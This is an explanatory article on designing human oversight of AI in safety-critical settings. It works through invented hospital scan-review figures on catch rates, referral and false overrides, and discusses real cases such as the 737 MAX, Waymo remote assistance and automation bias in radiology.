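# Designing human oversight of AI in safety-critical systems: trust, priorities for human attention, and false assurance

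## What a human in the loop is, and what the design must achieve

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system and steps in when its output would cause harm. Hospitals, airlines, factories and armed forces all use it, and they often call a system safe partly because someone can check or overrule it. The best-known form is the human in the loop, a person who must act or approve before the machine's output takes effect. Much of what designers know about oversight comes from automation such as autopilots, power stations and production lines, which posed the same problem decades ago.

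In this invented example, a hospital uses a tool that checks 1,000 head scans a day for bleeding. It gets 30 wrong, missing a bleed on some and marking one that isn't there on others. If the hospital adds a radiologist, what should change?

Fewer than 30 patients a day should end up with a wrong reading, but hiring her does not guarantee that. She has to find the 30 errors among 970 correct readings, and whenever she overrules the tool she may replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is a false override. Suppose she catches half of the tool's errors and falsely overrides 2 percent of its correct readings (these figures are also invented). She removes 15 errors and adds about 19, which leaves about 34 wrong readings a day, compared with 30 from the tool alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the general point that having an overseer present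 does not make the oversight reliable.

### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

A radiologist is in the loop if no reading from an AI tool reaches the ward until she signs it, and on the loop if the tool sends its readings straight to the emergency department while she watches and can step in. One product can put the same person in both positions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies its framework to automated insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes. The pump adjusts the background dose by itself, often while the wearer sleeps, and the wearer can override or suspend it at any time. At mealtimes, the wearer has to start the dose of extra insulin.

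The radiologist might also review a month of results together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight. Aggregate review can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as a slow loss of accuracy or a group of patients whose scans the tool reads badly. The remedies also differ, since the hospital can have the tool retrained, restrict it to certain patients or switch it off. But aggregate review cannot help a patient whose scan the tool has already misread. The framework has a further layer for compliance officers, who enforce regulations and contracts. These layers are all roles, and one person can hold several. For example, a radiologist who corrects a report and then tells the safety team that she keeps seeing the same mistake is working in two layers.

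An assessor should expect the term "human in the loop" to be used loosely. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data, and they trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where it meant rather different jobs. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, takes it to mean that people keep the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, and notes that this may be neither possible nor desirable. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list in-the-loop approaches alongside on-the-loop and "in-command" ones. When a safety document claims a human in the loop, it helps to ask whether the machine's output can affect anybody before the person has acted.

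### What oversight consists of

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

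Two parts of this definition matter most for a designer. Oversight must be "deliberate", so the hospital has to give somebody the task, train her for it and fit it into the working day. Oversight is also judged by its effect on harm, so neither a signature on every report nor a high count of overrides shows that it works; the radiologist in the 34-error day was busy but made things worse.

Oversight is a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, in which each intervention changes what the overseer sees next. Gaube and colleagues use bleeding on head scans as one example. The radiologist compares the tool's output with the image and notices that they disagree. She judges the risk to this patient, since a missed bleed can delay surgery and a false one can lead to unnecessary treatment. Then she decides whether to override the tool, and changes the report. The same four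 steps apply more slowly to the aggregate view. A safety officer sees a pattern in the errors and works out its clinical consequences, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the rest and informs the vendor.

The steps can fail separately, and each failure needs a different remedy, so when something goes wrong it helps to identify which step failed. An overseer may never notice the disagreement, may notice it but think it harmless, or may want to override but be unable to find the button.

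How much the cycle must achieve depends on the aim, and Gaube and colleagues name three, each more demanding than the last.

- Handover: the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In the hospital, the scan never reaches the tool's server, or the image is too poor for it to read, and the radiologist reads the scan herself. She needs a good enough grasp of the situation to take over safely.
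- Error detection: the person finds output that is wrong although the machine is running normally, and decides whether to override it. This is the hunt for the 30.
- Synergy: the person intervenes on the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, to the point where the two together do better than either would separately.

A design that supports handover does not protect against a wrong reading the AI gives with confidence, because nothing prompts the radiologist to take over. Supporting error detection can still do more harm than good if radiologists override too many correct readings, as in the invented figures. The hospital therefore has to state which aim it claims to meet before anyone can decide what evidence would support the claim.

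### Trust, reliance and the two ways to miss

How carefully the radiologist checks a scan depends a good deal on what she thinks of the tool. The standard vocabulary comes from two reviews of research on automation. In one, published in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rarely the target occurs. In the hospital example, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and that the tool misses 5 of these and wrongly marks 25 healthy scans (invented numbers that add up to the 30 errors). The tool has misjudged fewer than 3 percent of the healthy scans. But 25 of the 70 scans it marks are false alarms, more than one in three, and a radiologist who sees that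 rate every day may well stop taking the marks seriously.

Lee and See then separated trust from reliance in *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*, 2004). Trust is the attitude that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, namely what the person does with the machine's output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and self-confidence. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. A designer therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what people did.

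Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a machine, and their reliance on it, to how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. People can trust and rely on a machine too much or too little. As an example of over-reliance, Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Their example of under-reliance is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. More trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against studies that count an explanation as a success when it makes users trust the system more.

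Judging how far to trust the tool in the case at hand is the difficult part. A radiologist who believes the tool is right 97 percent of the time is correct on average, but that belief is nearly useless to her because it gives her no reason to look harder at one scan than at another. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool again makes 30 errors, 9 on 900 clean scans and 21 on 100 scans blurred by movement. It is 99 percent reliable on the clean scans and 79 percent reliable on the blurred ones. A radiologist who knows this can concentrate on the blurred scans, where most of the errors are. If she instead trusts the tool at 97 percent for both groups, she will look too little at the blurred scans and, if she has doubts, too much at the clean ones.

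Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine when it is wrong. A person may follow the machine's wrong output, which researchers call an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission.

A mammography experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 shows errors of commission, in which people follow wrong automated advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious the image is. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, among experienced readers as well as beginners.

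Lee and See's example of omission is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew's error was failing to step in, rather than accepting a bad recommendation. The equivalent in the scan room is a radiologist who misses a bleed because the tool did not mark it.

### What any overseer needs

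Effective oversight depends on more than the radiologist's character. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and have intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues build on this list by turning it into questions a designer can check. Most of the answers depend on the people who build the system and run the department.

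The human overseer first needs to see signs of an error in time to correct it. In the hospital, the interface has to show the original image as well as the tool's verdict, indicate how sure the tool is, and warn when the tool handles that type of scan badly. If it shows only "no bleeding", the overseer has nothing to check the verdict against.

She must then notice the signs and interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. Poor screens and too little viewing time make the signs harder to notice, while prior beliefs and lack of feedback distort how she interprets them. Her attention can also lapse. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They count this as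 a failure of self-control in their technical sense, even though the job causes it.

Overseers can have formal authority to override a system and still be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Overseers in this position may also become less attentive. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. Their feelings don't show that they knew less, but an overseer who feels that way has little reason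 to keep monitoring the system.

Whether reviewers have enough time can be calculated. If a careful reading takes five minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 scans a day take 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A hospital with one radiologist on duty does not have a second reader for every scan, even if its procedures require one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift and a ban on other duties during oversight work.

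Last, the intervention has to work. Sterz and colleagues exclude people who can only observe and people with what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not function or a role in which others ignore the overseer. Herrmann asks that people be able to start an intervention quickly, finish it, and sometimes undo it. It also has to come in time. If a patient has already been sent home because of a "no bleeding" result, a correction that evening may come too late, however easy it was to enter.

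Performance targets, rather than malice, are probably the most common reason that overseers lack fitting intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. The staff assigned to review the notices could have stopped wrong ones, but management rewarded volume, and according to the EDPS many staff processed the notices without proper review. A radiology department that ranks its staff by reports per hour creates the same conflict between speed and careful review.

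Even when every condition is met, an overseer should not have to intervene often. The EDPS checklist treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of bad design and says such a system should not be used until its makers have fixed it. Herrmann likewise thinks that people who must intervene routinely would do better to replace or reconfigure the machine. The checklist gives no figure for "frequent", so the hospital has to argue from the harm the errors do whether 30 in 1,000 is a tolerable load or a sign of a defective product.

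### The order of the work

The hospital should first decide what the radiologist does, because signing every report and reading only the difficult scans require different things of the tool. It can then estimate her catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that she detects and corrects. If that rate is very low, the hospital has to change her job before refining the tool's display. Because her hours are limited, it should next decide which scans she sees first, and then how to match her trust to the tool's reliability on those scans. A system that combines several sensors, such as a car with cameras and radar, also needs a separate check for weaknesses that the sensors share. Only after these steps can the person and machine be tested together, both before the system goes into use and while it runs. The safety claim and the legal duties that bear on it come last, because the claim can be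 no stronger than the test results.

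## Deciding what the person does, and how much simpler the machine can then be

A tool that reads every head scan has to handle patients who moved, metal clips from old operations, children's skulls and faulty scanners. If a radiologist reads those scans instead, the developers can leave them out of the tool's job and avoid much of the training data and testing they would have required. The tool can abstain, giving no reading and referring the scan to her when its estimate of uncertainty passes a threshold. Or the hospital can set operating limits, which state the conditions under which the tool may be used. Robotaxis use another arrangement, in which the machine keeps control and sends a question to a remote assistant.

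Each of these makes the machine's task easier but also creates new work, which a designer has to subtract from the work saved.

### What 150 referrals buy

Suppose the hospital's tool refers 150 of its 1,000 daily scans for human review (all the hospital's figures are invented). They are the 100 blurred scans, on which it would have made 21 errors, and 50 clean scans that it would have read correctly. It reads the other 850 alone and gets 9 wrong, compared with 30 when it read all 1,000 alone. Its error rate falls from 3 percent to about 1 percent. At five minutes each, the 150 reviews take 12.5 hours, compared with 83 hours for a second reading of all 1,000.

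The total also depends on the radiologist's own errors. The tool would have misread 21 of the 150 referred scans, or 14 percent. If she misreads 6 percent of them, she adds 9 errors and the day's total is 18. If she misreads 14 percent, the total is back at 30, and the hospital has used 12.5 hours of her time without reducing errors. Blurred scans are hard for people as well, so the hospital needs to know her error rate on referred scans, which is probably higher than her rate on an ordinary mix.

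The benefit also depends on which scans the tool refers. If it picked 150 at random, they would contain 4 or 5 of its errors on average, and about 25 would remain. The drop from 25 to 9 comes entirely from the component that decides when to refer. So the developers have simplified the reading model but have to build and test a second component, which can fail in its own way. For example, a model trained without examples of a rare kind of bleed may report "no bleeding" with high confidence, so the tool doesn't refer the scan.

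Developers can test this by moving the threshold and plotting the errors that remain against the number of scans referred. For example, 300 referrals might leave 6 errors instead of 9. The hospital would then spend another 12.5 hours to remove 3 errors from the tool's share, and might do better to use those hours elsewhere.

### Limits that a machine can recognise

Operating limits are simpler than abstention because people write the rule in advance. The hospital might use the tool only for adults and only with two models of scanner, and send all other cases to the radiologist. This works well when a plain fact, such as the patient's age, determines whether a case is within the limits, but less well when the machine has to detect the limit itself.

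Waymo's robotaxis had this problem on California's freeways. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from operating there without a driver. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

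A map can exclude a freeway but not a closure that a road crew set up an hour ago. If a car doesn't recognise the closure, nothing prompts it to stop or ask a person about it. The DMV therefore imposed a cruder limit that doesn't depend on the car's perception. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that, to get the limit lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo's cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but that figure is an average over all their driving and doesn't measure how they behave at a closure.

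### The person gets what the designer could not automate

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens, mainly in process plants and cockpits, when a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting.

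Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at controlling the process. Yet a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, and the operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter load. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, but someone just summoned by an alarm has had little time to build one. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing.

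The operator also can't watch closely all day. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument applies only in part to the radiologist. If she reads 150 difficult scans a day, she gets plenty of practice at those, but she loses the steady supply of ordinary scans that teach readers what normal looks like and that trainees learn from. The argument gets stronger as the tool improves and refers fewer scans to her. At five referrals a day, she would have little practice of any kind, yet she would face all 1,000 scans if the tool's server failed. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of monitors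 would never acquire the skills that the monitors of her day had gained as manual operators. Each department would need to measure whether skill declines while the tool is in use.

Her main remedy is practice, either through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. Aviation has adopted something similar, and *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes how pilots are encouraged to fly by hand occasionally. In the hospital, the radiologist could read 20 ordinary scans a day without the tool. This would take 100 minutes, which should be counted as part of the time the referral scheme requires.

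People are more than the weak component of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field too often treats human variability as a liability to control, although its standard fixes, such as training and procedures, would rarely work without it. Bainbridge notes that procedures can't cover every possibility, so it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. A radiologist who is left with the unusual cases therefore needs more than "agree" and "disagree" buttons. She should be able to order another scan, phone the ward or ask a colleague.

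### Dividing the work within a case

Besides choosing which cases go to the person, a designer can split the work within each case. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The hospital's tool might clean up the images, which helps with gathering, or mark a suspicious area, which is analysis. It might go further and recommend calling the surgeon, or page the surgeon itself.

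How much to automate depends partly on what happens when the machine fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned. When it failed, they performed worse, and they understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information to selecting the action. A plausible reason is that a person has to understand a case to decide it, but not to approve the machine's decision.

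Researchers have since disputed how widely this holds. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. The disagreement matters to a hospital because a radiologist is more like a licensed reactor operator than a laboratory volunteer. The meta-analysis gives the hospital good reason to compare a version that marks suspicious areas with one that recommends what to do, including on cases where the tool is wrong, but it does not establish which version will work better.

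### The time test

No division of labour works if the person is too slow. She can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs.

The left side has to include waiting and transmission times. A designer should use slow but realistic values, because the arrangement can fail in slow cases even when the average time is acceptable. Suppose a patient with a bleed needs the surgical team within 60 minutes of the scan (another invented figure). The scan waits 45 minutes before the radiologist opens it. She takes 5 minutes to read it and 5 to confirm her view with a colleague, and reaching the surgeon takes another 10. The total is 65 minutes, so the arrangement fails even though she read the scan quickly and correctly. Shortening the queue would help much more than speeding up her reading.

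Bainbridge argued that operators can shut down an industrial process by hand if they can leave it for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that fails within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) likewise list too little reaction time as one way people lose control of a system, even one far short of superintelligence.

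Supervised driving shows how the test can fail when the person is apparently attentive. In a supervised, or Level 2, car, the machine steers and controls the speed while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Volvo's researchers ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). After about 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

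These drivers had noticed the object but did not understand that they had to act. The researchers concluded that the automation should either not rely on the driver or make the need to act unmistakable.

The researchers staged the event to catch people out, so the 28 percent is not a crash rate for ordinary roads, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object. Drivers in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describe braking as their cars headed for a building or a moving train. These accounts show that timely takeovers happen, but drivers who took over in time are best placed to give them, and they can't show how many others were late. Comparisons with manual driving are more useful. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and had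 less time left before a collision.

Real crashes fit this pattern. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a car that hit an engineering vehicle in a construction zone in December 2022. The car braked and steered only as it reached the zone, and gave the driver no warning. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount the US road safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role, and judged that the design did not keep drivers engaged enough. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million cars to add more prominent alerts and extra checks. The Volvo result gives some reason to doubt that alerts are enough, because a driver can look where the alert directs and still not expect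 to have to brake.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies avoid much of this problem by keeping the remote person out of split-second decisions. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (*Advice, not control*, 2026). They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, an assistant answers, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. The median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad, and the whole exchange takes seconds.

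At 17 mph a car travels about 23 metres in three seconds, so a remote assistant who takes three seconds to answer is too late to help a child who steps out in front of it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a similar case in which a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote assistant started work after the collision, calling 911 and giving directions for moving the car to the kerb.

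Other companies divide the work between person and machine slightly differently. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes driverless trucks whose safety should not depend on a reply. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use actual remote driving, for which the time test is much stricter.

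A person who only advises the machine can still cause harm if the advice is wrong. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not yet give a probable cause.

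Up to that point, the car had done what a designer would want by stopping and requesting help. A car requests help with questions it can't settle alone, and on those questions it is also least able to tell a wrong answer from a right one. This weakens the companies' usual reassurance that their software would reject dangerous advice. For a question like this, a designer could require a second assistant to agree before the car moves. The added delay would matter little because the car is already stationary.

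The number of requests matters as much as their quality. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion. The outage also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which threatened the cars' link to human assistants when they needed help. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

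Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted in Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Part of Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they would send fewer requests. A hospital could have the same problem if a scanner update blurred every image. Daily referrals might jump from 150 to 600, and review time from 12.5 hours to 50. Staffing for the average day would not cover that, so the hospital needs a plan for scans that nobody has time to read.

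Outsiders can't yet calculate how close robotaxi companies are to the limit of what their remote staff can handle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, which would considerably reduce the staff's workload. But without the number of requests, outsiders can't tell whether 70 people are ample for 3,000 cars or barely enough.

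### Simplicity bought with an assumed pilot: the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a designer relies on a human response that nobody has tested realistically. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the angle was normal, and the pilots were supposed to counter it.

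Boeing tested false activations in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests triggered the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it in service. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that the same failure would set off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

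Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

By using one sensor, Boeing avoided having to compare two, but it relied on a human reaction that its own evidence called into question. The hospital would repeat the mistake if it left out a check for corrupted images because it assumed the radiologist would notice them. It could rely on her for that only after testing whether she notices them during an ordinary shift, with the phone ringing and other scans waiting.

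### Choosing an arrangement

The choice comes down to what the designer can demonstrate about the machine and the person.

| Arrangement | What the designer must show | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The machine meets the safety target alone, within its operating limits, and reaches a safe state when it fails | Errors too frequent or too harmful without a person |
| Referral | The machine refers most of its own errors, people do better than it on those cases, and cases can wait safely | Confident errors, or surges that exceed review capacity |
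| Supervision | People pass the time test, catch enough errors and make few false overrides | Harm that comes too fast, or errors too rare or too well hidden for people to find |
| No deployment | None of the other arrangements meets the target | A narrower use that does meet it |

It makes sense for the designer to start with the time test. If the person fails it, the designer can't count on her to prevent that harm, and the machine has to be safe enough without her or stay out of use. If she passes, the designer can compare referral with supervision, or combine them. Narrowing the machine's job is worth trying before giving up on the product. A tool that is too unreliable to report on scans might still be good enough to check them after the radiologist has read them. Reading the scans first also keeps her in practice, though it saves her no reading time.

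On the invented figures, referral looks best for the hospital, with 18 wrong readings a day if the radiologist misreads 6 percent of the difficult scans. The hospital might also want her to supervise the tool's readings of the 850 scans it keeps. She would then be looking for 9 errors in 850 readings, a lower proportion than the original 30 in 1,000. Whether that is worth her time depends on how many of the 9 she would find.

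## Estimating how many machine errors people will catch

With referral in place, the hospital's tool reads 850 scans a day alone and gets 9 of them wrong (all the hospital's figures are still invented). Whether the radiologist should check those 850 as well depends on the tool's error rate, p, her catch rate, d, and her false-override rate, f, which is the share of the tool's correct outputs that she overrides. Then

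remaining error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f.

The first term is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. With d at 50 percent and f at 2 percent, this gives the earlier result of about 34 errors in 1,000 scans, up from 30. On the 850 scans, the same rates cause a larger increase, from 9 errors to about 21, because she removes 4 or 5 and adds about 17.

She reduces the number of errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − p)/p. If the tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 readings, she must be more than about 32 times (970/30) as likely to override a wrong reading as a correct one. At 50 percent against 2 percent, she is only 25 times as likely. The threshold is about 93 for 9 errors in 850, and it would be about 332 if the developers improved the tool until it made 3 errors in 1,000. As the tool improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct readings that she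 might override, so the same radiologist can reduce errors with one version and add them with the next.

### Missed bleeds and false marks

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed bleed usually does more harm than a false mark. Of the tool's 30 errors on 1,000 scans, 5 were missed bleeds and 25 were false marks on healthy scans. If a missed bleed counts ten times as much as a false mark, the tool alone scores 5 × 10 + 25 = 75, where lower is better.

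If the radiologist checks at the same rates as before, half of the 5 missed bleeds remain, and she adds 0.9 by dismissing 2 percent of the 45 bleeds that the tool marked correctly, for a total of 3.4. Half of the 25 false marks also remain, and she adds 18.5 on healthy scans, for a total of 31. With each missed bleed counted as ten false marks, the score is 34 + 31 = 65. Compared with the tool alone, she makes more wrong readings but reduces the harm, as she would whenever a missed bleed counts for more than about four false marks.

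This result depends on the assumption that she dismisses a correct mark as rarely as she overrides a correct all-clear. Frequent false alarms could lead her to dismiss correct marks more often. If she dismisses 10 percent of them instead of 2 percent, missed bleeds rise to 7 a day, compared with 5 from the tool alone, and the score is 101. The hospital therefore needs separate catch and false-override rates for marks and for all-clears. Its clinicians should also agree on the weights before anyone sees the results, because people could justify almost any design by choosing the weights afterwards.

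### Telling errors apart, and being willing to act

An overseer can have a high catch rate without being good at spotting errors. The radiologist could catch all 30 errors by reversing every reading the tool gives, but this would also make the other 970 readings wrong.

A catch rate depends on both a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell errors from correct outputs, and their threshold, which is how much evidence they require before acting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence, separates the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One recognises 84 percent of the old faces and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98 percent of the old faces but mistakes 50 percent of the new ones for old. Their memories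 are equally good, but their overall scores are 84 and 74 percent because the second person says yes more readily.

To calculate sensitivity, one converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtracts:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate).

Textbooks write it as d′, which has nothing to do with the catch rate d used here. For the radiologist, z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is −2.05, so her sensitivity is 2.05, about the same as that of the two people with the faces. If it stays fixed and only her threshold moves, her results on the 1,000 scans look like this (invented figures, using the simplest version of the theory):

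| When she overrides | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong readings per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On slight suspicion | 85% | 15% | 150 |
| As in the example above | 50% | 2% | 34 |
| Only on strong evidence | 25% | 0.32% | 26 |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 30 |

If all errors count equally, 26 is about the best she can do, and that means letting through three-quarters of the tool's errors. To do much better, she would need higher sensitivity. More time, an earlier scan to compare with, or a call to the ward might provide it. Telling her to be more vigilant would mostly lower her threshold, which would move her to a higher row of the table.

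The rarer the errors, the higher the best threshold for intervening. If the tool got a third of its readings wrong, the same radiologist would catch about 75 percent of the errors at her best threshold. If it got 3 percent wrong, she would catch about 25 percent. An overseer who rarely finds errors has good reason to intervene less readily, even if her eyesight and training haven't changed. A catch rate measured on a test set full of errors will therefore probably overstate the rate in ordinary work, and most of the experiments below used such test sets.

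Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The machine's advice alone can also shift the threshold. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a person who receives a recommendation judges it together with the case, and whether the two match affects how much evidence the person thinks is enough. So the hospital can't assume that the radiologist's threshold in unaided work will stay the same when she can see the tool's verdict.

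### How many errors people have caught

In the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, more experienced readers caught more of the system's errors, but even the very experienced group missed more than half. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that Dratsch and colleagues made the first 10 suggested ratings correct so that the readers would trust the system, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced readers 25 percent and very experienced readers 45 percent. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time.

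The AI in that experiment was fake, no patient depended on the ratings, and the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than that of tools in clinical use. With real patients, readers might catch more errors because they took more care, but they might also catch fewer because errors would be much rarer. The figures show that large numbers of experts can follow wrong advice, but they give only a rough idea of how many would do so in a screening clinic.

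Those readers were shown a wrong suggestion. For errors of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and its cases had an unusually high number of errors, but it suggests that a radiologist working with the tool may overlook bleeds she would have found alone, so her unaided detection rate is not a safe estimate of her catch rate.

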